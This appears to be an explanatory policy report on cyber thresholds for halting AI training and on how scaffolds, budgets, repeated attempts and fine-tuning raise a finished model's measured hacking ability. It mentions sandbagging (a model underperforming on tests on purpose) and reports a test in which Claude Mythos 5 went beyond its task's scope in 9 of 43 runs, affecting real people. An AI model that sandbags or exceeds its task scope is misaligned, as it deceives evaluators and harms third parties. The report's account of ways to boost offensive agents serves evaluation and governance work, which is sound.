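# Cyber thresholds for halting AI training when finished models keep improving

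## What a cyber threshold for halting training is, and why a finished model's score can rise

A cyber threshold is the level of hacking ability at which an AI company, or a group of governments, has decided that a model becomes dangerous. Under some safety policies and proposals, when a model reaches that level, one company (or every company, under an agreement among states) stops training more capable models. Even if nobody changes a model, its measured ability can rise from below the threshold one January to above it the next, because someone has found a better way to use the model or has paid for it to run longer.

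### From training run to release

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Post-training comes afterwards and usually costs far less. The developer may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Once the weights stop changing, the developer has a fixed model.

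A fixed model only produces text. To open a file or contact another computer, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Identical weights can produce very different work in two scaffolds, often for mundane reasons. For example, one scaffold might cut off a long output just before a line needed for the task, while the other keeps the full output and saves notes from earlier steps.

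Testers measure hacking ability by running the model and its scaffold on practice targets. A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle that the model solves by recovering a hidden string, which makes it easy to mark. A cyber range is a simulated computer network, where an attack may have to pass through several machines. The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). The score therefore depends on the scaffold, tools and budget as well as the model, and another tester could choose all three differently.

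Elicitation means choosing them so that the model performs as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score the model could reach with better elicitation. The test result doesn't show how large this gap is. It becomes apparent when someone else gets the model to perform better.

After testing, the developer releases the model in one of two main forms, hosted or open-weight. Users can reach a hosted model only through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor and restrict their use or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies.

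### Counting attempts

Models do not perform identically each time, so testers often give them several tries. They report the outcome as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, probability of failing ten times in a row, so its pass@10 is about 65%. If it solves the task in only 1% of attempts, its pass@10 is below 10%, but with 69 attempts it has about a 50% chance of solving the task at least once.

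The formula applies to one task at a time. A model that averages 10% over ten tasks might solve one of them every time and the other nine never. Its average pass@10 would then still be 10%, because extra attempts wouldn't help on any of the tasks. Testers need results for each task to know whether extra attempts would raise the score.

The right k depends on the attacker. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times without being noticed, and will usually recognise success. An intruder in a closely monitored network may set off an alarm on the first failure. If a rule specifies a score but no k, it is unclear which of these attackers it covers.

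### Where OpenAI and others have drawn the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for AI abilities that could cause severe harm, contains a halt of this kind. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has two levels for hacking, High and Critical, and the halt applies at Critical, the upper level. At High, a model can, for example, automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release.

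A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools attached and no human intervention, it can find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owners have strengthened against attack. The second is that, when someone gives it only a broad goal, it can work out new ways of attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack itself. The prescribed response is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

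That wording has been stable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company uses to meet Californian and European legal requirements, repeats both conditions as its top tier for cyber offense. OpenAI first acted on them in August 2026, when it paused part of the work on its unreleased Astra model because it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. Later that month, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of that framework dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the two conditions on September 1, in its *Path to Astra* (2026).

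The text gives no number, so "many" systems could mean five or five hundred. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as attacks by human experts, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The indicative thresholds are the closest thing in the framework to a trigger level, the measured score at which a halt starts. A drafter can set the trigger level below the cyber threshold itself, and the gap between them is the elicitation margin.

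OpenAI's zero-day condition applies to a "tool-augmented" model, so a fixed model can meet it years after training if its tools get good enough. The halt binds only OpenAI and lasts until the company has specified adequate standards. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, which presupposes that development can continue once the safeguards do so.

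Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also once promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities outran its means of controlling them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It argued that the world may end up less safe if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections. That is a serious objection to any halt by a single company, and the main reason to want an international one.

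In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a consensus statement on red lines in AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Under its red line on cyberattacks, no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories measured danger by the damage done, whereas OpenAI looks at the kind of target. Their red line also doesn't specify when a system must have gained the ability. Read literally, it means that a model everyone judged safe at release would cross the line on the day somebody worked out how to make it carry out such attacks, even if training had stopped long before.

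### One model, tested twice

Suppose a test consists of 100 hacking tasks, and governments have agreed to halt the training of stronger models as soon as any model solves 50.

- In January a company finishes training a model, Heron. It solves 38 tasks.
- In March the company releases Heron.
- In June one of two things happens. Either a rival's newer model solves 55 tasks and training halts everywhere, or no model reaches 50 and training continues.
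- The following January an outside team runs the test on Heron again. It solves 57.

If training halted in June, every government and company may have fully kept to the agreement, yet a second model is now above the threshold, and this one is already public. If training continued, developers started every run in the meantime on the assumption that Heron's score was 38. That assumption may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right and become outdated, depending on what happened between the two tests.

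### Four causes of a late crossing

One possibility is that the January test was too weak. Heron could already have solved 57 tasks with the scaffolds people had and the money they were spending at the time, but the testers failed to find this out. A tool may have crashed, or Heron may have refused tasks because it was trained to decline requests for help with hacking. A model may also do worse on a test than it would in real use, which is known as sandbagging. In this case, the danger was the same in January but people learned of it late, and the halt should have started then. The remedy is a better test before release. The drafter has to decide who runs it, since a developer whose training would stop at a score of 50 has little reason to look for points the test missed.

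OpenAI offers a usable standard for how good the test has to be. It aims to test at the highest-capability settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with "the best presently-available scaffolds", and with fine-tuning as well if it plans to release the weights. Because this standard covers only scaffolds available at the time, the test was weak if the testers left out a scaffold that already existed, but not if someone wrote it six months later. In the second case, Heron's ability in use really did rise. OpenAI accepts that this will happen, and regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

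The outside team may also have used more computing time, running the same weights and scaffold with a larger token budget or more attempts. The ten attempts that turn 10% into 65% are the simplest case, and they cost about ten times as much as one. Of the four causes, this is the easiest to foresee, because a tester can run the model at several budgets and see whether the score is still rising at the largest. It also shows why a threshold such as "solves 50 tasks" has no definite meaning unless it states how much the attacker may spend. A sum that only a state would have spent in the first year may be within a criminal group's reach in the next.

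The score may also have risen because someone built a better scaffold. This takes ingenuity more than money, and anyone with access to the model can try. A test in January could not have included a program that nobody had written yet. A training halt would not prevent such gains either, because writing a scaffold involves no training. The drafter's remaining options are to allow for these gains in advance, with a margin, or to control who can use the model and for what.

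Finally, someone may have changed the model's weights by training it further, for example by fine-tuning it on solved hacking tasks. Strictly speaking, the model that scored 57 is then a new model derived from Heron. Whether the halt forbade making it depends on how the drafter defined training. A definition that covers only training above a large amount of computing would allow it. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have risen significantly. This avoids a lot of unnecessary retesting, but it depends on someone noticing when a model's abilities have risen that much.

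*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is the classic evidence that such later work can take little compute. Davidson and colleagues collected published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared these techniques by estimating how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without them. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training compute. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, a model trained with about 20 times as much compute, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics.

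Most of the techniques in the review improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original run. Davidson and colleagues used an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, and 1% of that is $500,000. Many organisations that could not have trained GPT-4 could afford that. The review is old now, none of the benchmarks in its summary measures hacking, and Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single estimate. These limits make it poor evidence of how many points Heron would gain, but it is still good evidence that people other than the developer can afford to improve a finished model.

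The review also shows why sorting gains into the four causes takes care, since the causes tend to occur together in real cases. One scaffold it covers, LATS, improved results on a programming benchmark by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But LATS also cost about 80 times as much to run as simple prompting, so the whole gain can't be credited to its design.

A tester can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. The tester first runs Heron's original weights in the original scaffold at the original budget, to check that the score is still about 38. The second run raises only the budget, and the third returns to the original budget and swaps in the new scaffold. If neither change accounts for the rise, the tester checks whether the second team used altered weights. For every method that helped, the tester also checks whether it was available on the date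 of the first test. These steps aren't hard if someone kept the weights, scaffold, settings and logs from that January. A developer has no particular reason to keep them for years, so the drafter has to require it.

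## How scaffolds, tools and prompts raise a fixed model's hacking performance

Davidson and colleagues' review shows that improving a finished model can be cheap, but it does not show how much such work improves hacking. Hacking may benefit more than most skills, because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked. Success brings access or secret information that was out of reach before. A program can check for this, so an agent can fail, change its approach and try again for days unsupervised. Attackers also have a motive to pay for these attempts. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) that ransomware alone moves an estimated billion dollars or more a year from victims to attackers.

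Success is easier to check when a model has to recover a hidden string than in ordinary programming, because a recovered string needs no review. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *CyberEvolver* that a person still has to review a change to a program, since even thorough tests can't guarantee that the change is a good one.

### Targets that can be reset and targets that cannot

The gain from scaffolds, tools and prompts, like the choice of k, depends largely on what a failed attempt does to the target. An attacker can restore a private copy of a program after every failure, or run a hundred copies side by side. Neither is possible against a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords, or a network whose defenders block an address once they notice it. Wei and colleagues call the first kind of target non-stateful and the second stateful.

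The division is not entirely sharp, because an attacker can practice. If reconnaissance reveals what software a network runs, the attacker can build a copy of the network, improve the agent on it for as long as the money lasts, and then use the improved agent for a single attempt on the real network.

OpenAI sets two conditions for its Critical level. Finding unknown flaws in software and turning them into working attacks can mostly be done on copies of the software, while carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target mostly has to be done on the target itself. A later improvement could therefore enable a model to meet the first condition but leave it well short of the second.

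### Five ways to improve one agent

Wei and colleagues measured what an attacker could gain from a small amount of computing and no outside help. Their agent runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model issues a command, receives the result and adds both to its memory, then repeats this until it solves the task or reaches a limit of N rounds. In the outer loop, the agent clears its memory and restarts the task, for up to k attempts in total. If the target doesn't reset, k is 1.

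An attacker can change this agent in five ways:

- Raise k, so that the agent makes more fresh attempts.
- Raise N, so that each attempt lasts longer.
- Rewrite the prompt after each failure. The same model reads the log of the failed attempt and adds short advice to the task description: one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try.
- Train the model on its own successes on practice tasks.
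- Rewrite the workflow, the part of the scaffold that decides how the model's replies turn into actions. The same model proposes new versions, and the attacker keeps whichever scores best on practice tasks.

The first three use computing time during the attack, while the last two use it beforehand. Only self-training changes the model's weights, and it requires access to them.

Wei and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in a scaffold that New York University researchers had built for capture-the-flag tasks. They used three benchmarks. The first, InterCode CTF, has 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues dropped 10 as unsolvable, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test. The other two benchmarks were the 200 test tasks of NYU CTF, from a university competition, and the 40 tasks of Cybench, from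 four other competitions.

On the 36 InterCode test tasks, the agent's average success rate was 0.58 for a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. With eight hours on one H100 data-centre chip, the best methods raised this by more than 40%, to above 0.81. The computing cost less than $36.

Most of that gain needed no ingenuity. When the agent simply repeated its attempts, the share of tasks it had solved at least once rose from 58% after one attempt to 68% after two, 75% after five and 81% after ten. Wei and colleagues cite a standard formula for this kind of slowing growth, which can be written as

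$$\text{pass@}k \approx e^{-c\,k^{-b}}$$

with $c$ and $b$ positive. Setting $c = 0.54$ and $b = 0.40$ reproduces the scores at one, five and ten attempts to within a percentage point. If the curve kept that shape, reaching 90% would take about 60 attempts.

Wei and colleagues rank prompt rewriting as the most dangerous method under the eight-hour budget, which allows at most 15 attempts with rewritten prompts or 33 without. But its advantage looks small in their results, where an average of 6.7 of the 36 InterCode tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts with rewriting, compared with 7.0 without it. A tester who only repeated the attempts would have found nearly all of the gain on these tasks.

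Longer attempts helped less. Performance in a single attempt stopped improving at about 40 rounds, partly because the agent got stuck. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, it repeated itself from round 5 until the end. On the harder benchmarks, a single 20-round attempt at each task solved only about 6 of the 200 NYU CTF tasks and between 2 and 3 of the 40 Cybench tasks. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds added fewer than two solved tasks on either benchmark. It also increased the number of NYU CTF runs that failed because the scaffold couldn't parse the model's output, from 14 to 60.

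In a very small self-training experiment, Wei and colleagues ran the agent once over the 54 practice tasks and fine-tuned the model on its 33 successful runs. After five passes through this data, the model's pass@k on the test tasks was higher than the original's at every k they plotted. Ten passes raised its single-attempt score on the practice tasks further, but its attempts became more alike, so its pass@k fell behind at larger k. The average number of runs that ended with the agent repeating one command also doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8. An attacker who could make many attempts would do better to stop training early, though one with a single attempt might train for longer.

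The evidence that self-training helped at all is weaker than the plotted curves suggest. In the accompanying analysis of failures, the original model left an average of 16.2 test tasks unsolved per run, and the trained versions left 16.8 and 16.6. Rewriting the workflow reduced the average to 13.2 after two rounds of revision, but seven more rounds brought no further improvement. For a target that can't be reset, that gain of three tasks in 36 is more relevant than the 40%.

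So the famous figure comes from easy tasks on which an old and fairly small model already succeeded more than half the time. It may still understate what attackers can do, since Wei and colleagues excluded human help and outside information. People were already improving hacking agents by hand. In 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, refined an agent's opening instructions after studying its failures. The same year, Google's Project Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a system that used a language model to find flaws in real software.

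### An agent that rewrites its scaffold for each target

CyberEvolver automates that kind of manual work. It starts from a deliberately simple agent and changes nearly everything around the model separately for each target, without changing the model's weights. It can edit four layers of the scaffold: the general strategy in the standing instructions, the rules for using the command line, the code that filters the target's responses, and a library of specialist notes that the agent can load when needed.

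After a failed attempt, a language model condenses the log, keeping commands and important findings word for word. It then lists the likely causes of the failure, links them to the layers and scores the attempt's progress from 0 to 100. The program uses these scores only to choose which versions to develop further. It makes several variants of each chosen version, discards any that don't run and tries the rest on the target. It develops several versions in parallel so that one bad edit doesn't spoil all later attempts. It stops when a variant succeeds or after 16 attempts.

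Fan and colleagues compared CyberEvolver with 16 independent attempts by the unchanged starting agent. They tested four open models on three benchmarks: NYU CTF, AutoPenBench (33 simulated break-ins) and CVE-Bench (40 real flaws in web applications). They ran CVE-Bench both with and without a description of the flaw. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first by the unchanged agent and then by CyberEvolver.

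| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2.5 | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 20.3 → 35.5 | 39.6 → 54.7 | 22.4 → 32.9 | 20.3 → 29.2 |
| AutoPenBench | 51.5 → 60.6 | 60.6 → 72.7 | 42.4 → 66.7 | 24.3 → 63.6 |
| CVE-Bench, flaw not described | 15.0 → 25.0 | 20.0 → 37.5 | 17.5 → 27.5 | 15.0 → 32.5 |
| CVE-Bench, flaw described | 27.5 → 32.5 | 37.5 → 45.0 | 30.0 → 40.0 | 27.5 → 32.5 |

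The average gain over the 16 combinations is 13.6 percentage points, but individual gains range from 5 to 39 points. Two large results on AutoPenBench pull the average above the median, which is about 10. The benchmarks are also small, so a 5-point gain on CVE-Bench is two tasks and the 39-point gain is 13 tasks. Within this group, the strongest model didn't benefit least. Kimi-K2.5 started with the highest score on every benchmark and gained 13 points on average, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

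### Why more attempts stopped helping

The comparison with 16 attempts by the unchanged agent rules out retrying alone as the explanation. Going from one attempt to four raised that agent's score by about 7 points on average, but the next twelve attempts added only 1.4 points.

A curve this flat means that the agent had almost no chance of solving most of the unsolved tasks. With a 10% chance per attempt, it would have solved 34% of tasks within four attempts and 81% within sixteen. Fan and colleagues attribute the flat curve to the agent following the same rules for planning and using tools in every attempt, so that it kept missing the same things. On one puzzle, which only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the original agent overlooked a clue in the target's responses and used its whole budget on a dead end. A version three generations later noticed the clue and solved the puzzle in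 18 steps.

More than four attempts can still help. On CVE-Bench, agents given a description of the flaw gained an average of 3.6 points from the extra twelve attempts, and Wei and colleagues' agent was still improving after its fourth attempt at the InterCode tasks. The model could probably solve those tasks, but not reliably, which is when repeated attempts help. If the success rate stops rising with more attempts, this scaffold has reached its limit, but another might still get further with the same model.

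Letting an agent rewrite itself doesn't guarantee these gains. Fan and colleagues also tried HGM, a method that evolves coding agents. With Kimi-K2.5 on CVE-Bench without descriptions, HGM solved 10 of the 40 tasks after 640 evaluations, while CyberEvolver solved 15 with at most 16 attempts per task. Nearly three-quarters of HGM's variants changed only the code the agent uses to call its tools. ACE, which keeps written advice and leaves the rest of the scaffold unchanged, also did worse than CyberEvolver, even when it could build up separate advice for each target over 16 rounds. In that setup it reached 54.5% on AutoPenBench with Kimi-K2.5, less than the unchanged agent achieved in 16 attempts.

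CyberEvolver used 17.5% fewer tokens on average than 16 attempts by the unchanged agent. Some of that saving may come from stopping at the first success, whereas the unchanged agent always made all 16 attempts. The bigger limitation is that the method needs a target it can attack repeatedly. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether a scaffold evolved against one target does better on the next, so their results are weak evidence of how much the method would help an intruder who gets one try at a live network.

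### Studies in which the scaffold mattered less

Fan and colleagues started from a minimal agent, which left a lot of room for improvement. Several 2026 studies suggest that there is much less room when a strong model already has a good general-purpose scaffold.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five older scaffolds for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. On XBOW, a benchmark of 104 web-application tasks, they scored between 27% and 39% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with the later GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that many of the scaffolds' features made up for faults that newer models no longer have. For example, a module that summarises earlier steps is much less useful when the model can read far longer texts.

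The paper describes the gap as shrinking by about half, but this refers to the gap relative to the scores. In percentage points, it shrank from 12 to 9. On a second benchmark of 13 machines, the scaffolds converge only without Cochise, which specialises in company networks. Cochise stayed at 4 machines while the others rose to 7 or 8.

*Cochise* (2026), a paper on a later version of that scaffold, also reports that researchers gradually replaced complex early designs with simpler ones as models improved, although extra structure still helps small models. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) reports that on easy penetration-testing tasks, most single-agent scaffolds did about as well as the best multi-agent ones.

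The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores on a set of coding tasks range from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an experiment with three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. That corresponds to a typical difference between scaffolds of under 3 percentage points, even at a success rate of 50%, where the difference would be largest. The scaffold did affect token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so an attacker on a fixed budget could make about twice as many attempts with the first.

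*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) provides the clearest test on hacking tasks. It ran general coding agents without security-specific features on the XBOW benchmark and compared their results with published scores for specialised scaffolds using the same or a closely matching model. With GPT-5, the specialised scaffold MAPTA had solved 76.9% of the tasks, while OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, averaged 67.3%. With GPT-5.2, Deng and colleagues' new scaffold, PentestGPT v2, scored 85.0% and Codex scored 79.8%. When tasks solved in either of two runs were counted, Codex exceeded the published scores of both specialised scaffolds.

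Codex solved fewer tasks when its prompt included security advice. It solved 70 tasks in each of two runs with its standard prompt, 64 and 58 with a detailed security prompt, and 60 and 68 with another version. Two runs per prompt are too few to prove that such advice lowers performance, but the results give no evidence that a better prompt alone can greatly improve a fixed model's performance.

### Where the scaffold still made a large difference

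The same study also contains evidence for the other side. When Dhakal and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two other general coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, its average score fell to 53% and 50%, respectively. The choice among the three off-the-shelf agents affected the score more than all of MAPTA's special features did.

A newer model showed a similar gap on harder tasks. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 attempted 70 tasks that involved attacking the core of an operating system. It solved 31 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 20 in OpenCode, with the same prompts, tools and limit on tool calls. Of the ten runs examined more closely in each scaffold, all ten in Claude Code reached the final check. In OpenCode, five reached it and six hit the call limit. The advantage disappeared on the 20 Windows tasks, where the model solved six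 in OpenCode and five in Claude Code.

Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, found a wider spread with a weaker model. They ran alias2-mini, a mid-range model, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. The two best scaffolds solved 15 each and the worst solved 7. The gap was partly due to budget, since the worst scaffold capped each run at $10 and 100 turns. It issued only 386 commands in total, against 8,370 for one of the best. Four scaffolds working at the same time and sharing their findings solved 19. The researchers chose a mid-range model partly because a stronger one would have solved the easy tasks in every scaffold and hidden the differences. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the model.

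The table sets these comparisons side by side. In each row the model is the same, or nearly so, and the scaffold differs.

| Study | Model and tasks | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2, XBOW | 54% (plain command line) | 85% (PentestGPT v2) | 31 |
| Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-5.2, XBOW | 80% (Codex) | 85% (PentestGPT v2) | 5 |
| Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-5, XBOW | 50% (Pi) | 67% (Codex) | 17 |
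| *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* | Sonnet 4.6, operating-system tasks | 29% (OpenCode) | 44% (Claude Code) | 16 |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | alias2-mini, Cybench | 21% (worst of five) | 45% (best of five) | 24 |

### What explains the conflict

The first two rows strongly suggest that a scaffold's measured gain depends on what it is compared with. Both concern the same specialised scaffold, PentestGPT v2, on the same benchmark and model generation, yet it seems to add 31 points in one and 5 in the other. Deng and colleagues compared it with a plain command line and simple prompting, while Dhakal and colleagues compared it with Codex, a mature coding agent. Going by these scores, Codex already supplies about 26 of the 31 points. PentestGPT v2's lead over the Codex average may be nearer 3 points, because its 85% was the best of three runs and its own average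 was 83%. The comparison isn't exact, because Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun PentestGPT v2 themselves, the budgets differed, and they had to repair about 40 of the 104 tasks. But those problems would have to be very large to account for 26 points.

Benchmark ceilings explain some of the rest. In the same Codex scaffold, the later GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on XBOW, so a better scaffold could add less than 8 points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the same problem in comparisons between models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview looked no better than GPT-5.5 partly because both scored close to the maximum on many benchmarks, and harder tests later revealed a large gap. Scaffolds that score about the same on an easy benchmark may also differ more on a harder one.

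How much a scaffold helps also depends on the length of the task. Deng and colleagues added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time, with GPT-5.2 throughout. Better tool connections raised the XBOW score from 54% to 68%, a planner that estimates how hard each line of attack is raised it to 77%, and an external memory raised it to 85%. On a simulated company network with five machines, the agent took over two machines with or without the better tools, three once it had the planner, and four once it also had the memory. Most XBOW tasks take one to three steps, whereas an attack on the network takes five to ten. A sample of 200 failed runs of the older scaffolds fits this pattern. On XBOW, better tools could fix 68% of the failures. On the network, 79% came from losing track of earlier findings or sticking with a bad plan. A strong model might therefore gain little from a new scaffold on short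 puzzles but a good deal on long attacks, which are closer to what a cyber threshold is meant to catch.

The match between model and scaffold may also affect performance. In both direct comparisons of coding agents, the agent made by the model's own developer won, and Dhakal and colleagues warn that Codex may suit OpenAI's models better than rival agents do. If so, an outside tester who uses one neutral scaffold for every model will tend to underrate the models.

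I think this evidence shows that a better scaffold gives large gains mostly when it replaces a poor one. I am inferring this from older models, since none of these studies tests a model as strong as GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview with both a specialised scaffold and a good general one, on tasks the model often fails. CyberEvolver is the main possible exception, because it adapts to each target and nobody has yet tried it from a strong starting scaffold.

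Heron solved 38 tasks one January and 57 the next. That 19-point rise would be unsurprising if the first test had used a plain command line, but that test would then have been too weak, because better scaffolds already existed. If the testers had used a good coding agent from the start, the results so far suggest that a new general-purpose scaffold alone would be unlikely to produce so large a rise. An investigator should then look first at the number of attempts, adaptation to individual targets and changes to the weights.

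## Testing a model near its limit: budgets, attempts and causes of low scores

Heron's January score of 38 can support a rule only if the people who measured it got close to the most the model could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues for testing at that limit in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A tester who wants a score near the limit would proceed in this order:

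1. Choose tasks that the model can't have seen in training, that strong models still often fail, and that resemble the attacks named in the threshold.
2. Use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with the developer's safeguards switched off.
3. Run it in the best scaffold known at the time, and in at least one other.
4. Raise the token budget until the score levels off, or until the budget exceeds what the relevant attackers could spend.
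5. Repeat every task several times.
6. Check the logs, then publish the score with every limit that applied to it.

It helps to fix refusals and scaffold faults before raising the budget or the number of attempts, because a larger budget is wasted on a model that keeps refusing, and ten attempts in a scaffold that loses the model's notes will mostly repeat the same failure.

### Tasks, refusals and tools

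Most public benchmarks are now too easy to test a model near its limit. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said the firm's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). A tester using these benchmarks can easily mistake the maximum score for the limit of the model's ability.

The security company Irregular writes its own tasks and keeps them private. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the strongest models available scored near zero on the company's hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year. A test of only those tasks would have gone from useless to informative within months, and may since have become too easy. A rule that names a fixed list of tasks therefore needs a procedure for replacing them and a way to keep old and new scores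 comparable.

Keeping the test tasks secret creates a problem for an international agreement, since a government is unlikely to halt its companies' training because of a score on tasks it has never seen. The parties could let each other's experts inspect the tasks in confidence and stop using any that leak.

Refusals can also lower scores, because a model that declines a task gets the same mark as one that can't do it. On a set of requests meant to get around its safeguards, OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Heron could solve 57 tasks but refused some of them at random. It would score about 5 at Astra's refusal rate and about 23 at Sol's. Refusal rates on ordinary test tasks will be different, but if testers leave the safeguards on, measured hacking ability can fall from one model to the next while real ability rises.

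Switching off a model's safeguards is standard in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). AISI did so when it tested two Astra models on its hardest cyber range, and warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect public use. The score without safeguards is still the relevant one for halting training, because the rule is about what the weights can do, and someone who steals or downloads them can often train the refusals away.

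Testing in this way can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the task in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then standard in its hacking tests but no longer is. Cutting the connection makes a test safer but removes a tool that most attackers have. Testers can partly compensate for this by supplying offline copies of manuals and software.

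The choice of scaffold can change the score by a few points to about 30, as the comparisons of coding agents and specialised scaffolds showed. A model may do best in its own developer's agent, so a tester should include that agent alongside any neutral one.

### What a larger budget adds

Testers cap each attempt by tokens, turns, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. These caps used to have little effect on scores because most models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so longer attempts mainly cost more.

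That changed around November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study AISI carried out with Irregular. Each tested models released before and during that month on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, far more than usual. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI also added a compaction tool, which let the model keep track of more of its history within that limit, and Irregular used a similar method.

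Larger token budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more and were still improving at budgets where the older ones' gains had slowed. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

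At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost for 1,000 turns ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. At AISI's average, a test of 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000. That is very little for a company that trains such models, and many criminal groups could afford it too.

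Longer tasks cost far more. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solve on the range AISI used for the Astra models took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With an eight-hour time limit, most of those successful runs would have failed, however many tokens the tester allowed.

AISI and Irregular acknowledge that they tested only hacking, and that results from METR, an independent evaluator, suggest the gains may not continue on all software engineering tasks. They also say they couldn't measure how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds, although comparing models in the same type of scaffold suggested that the model mattered. They had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves and plateaus might shift with more data.

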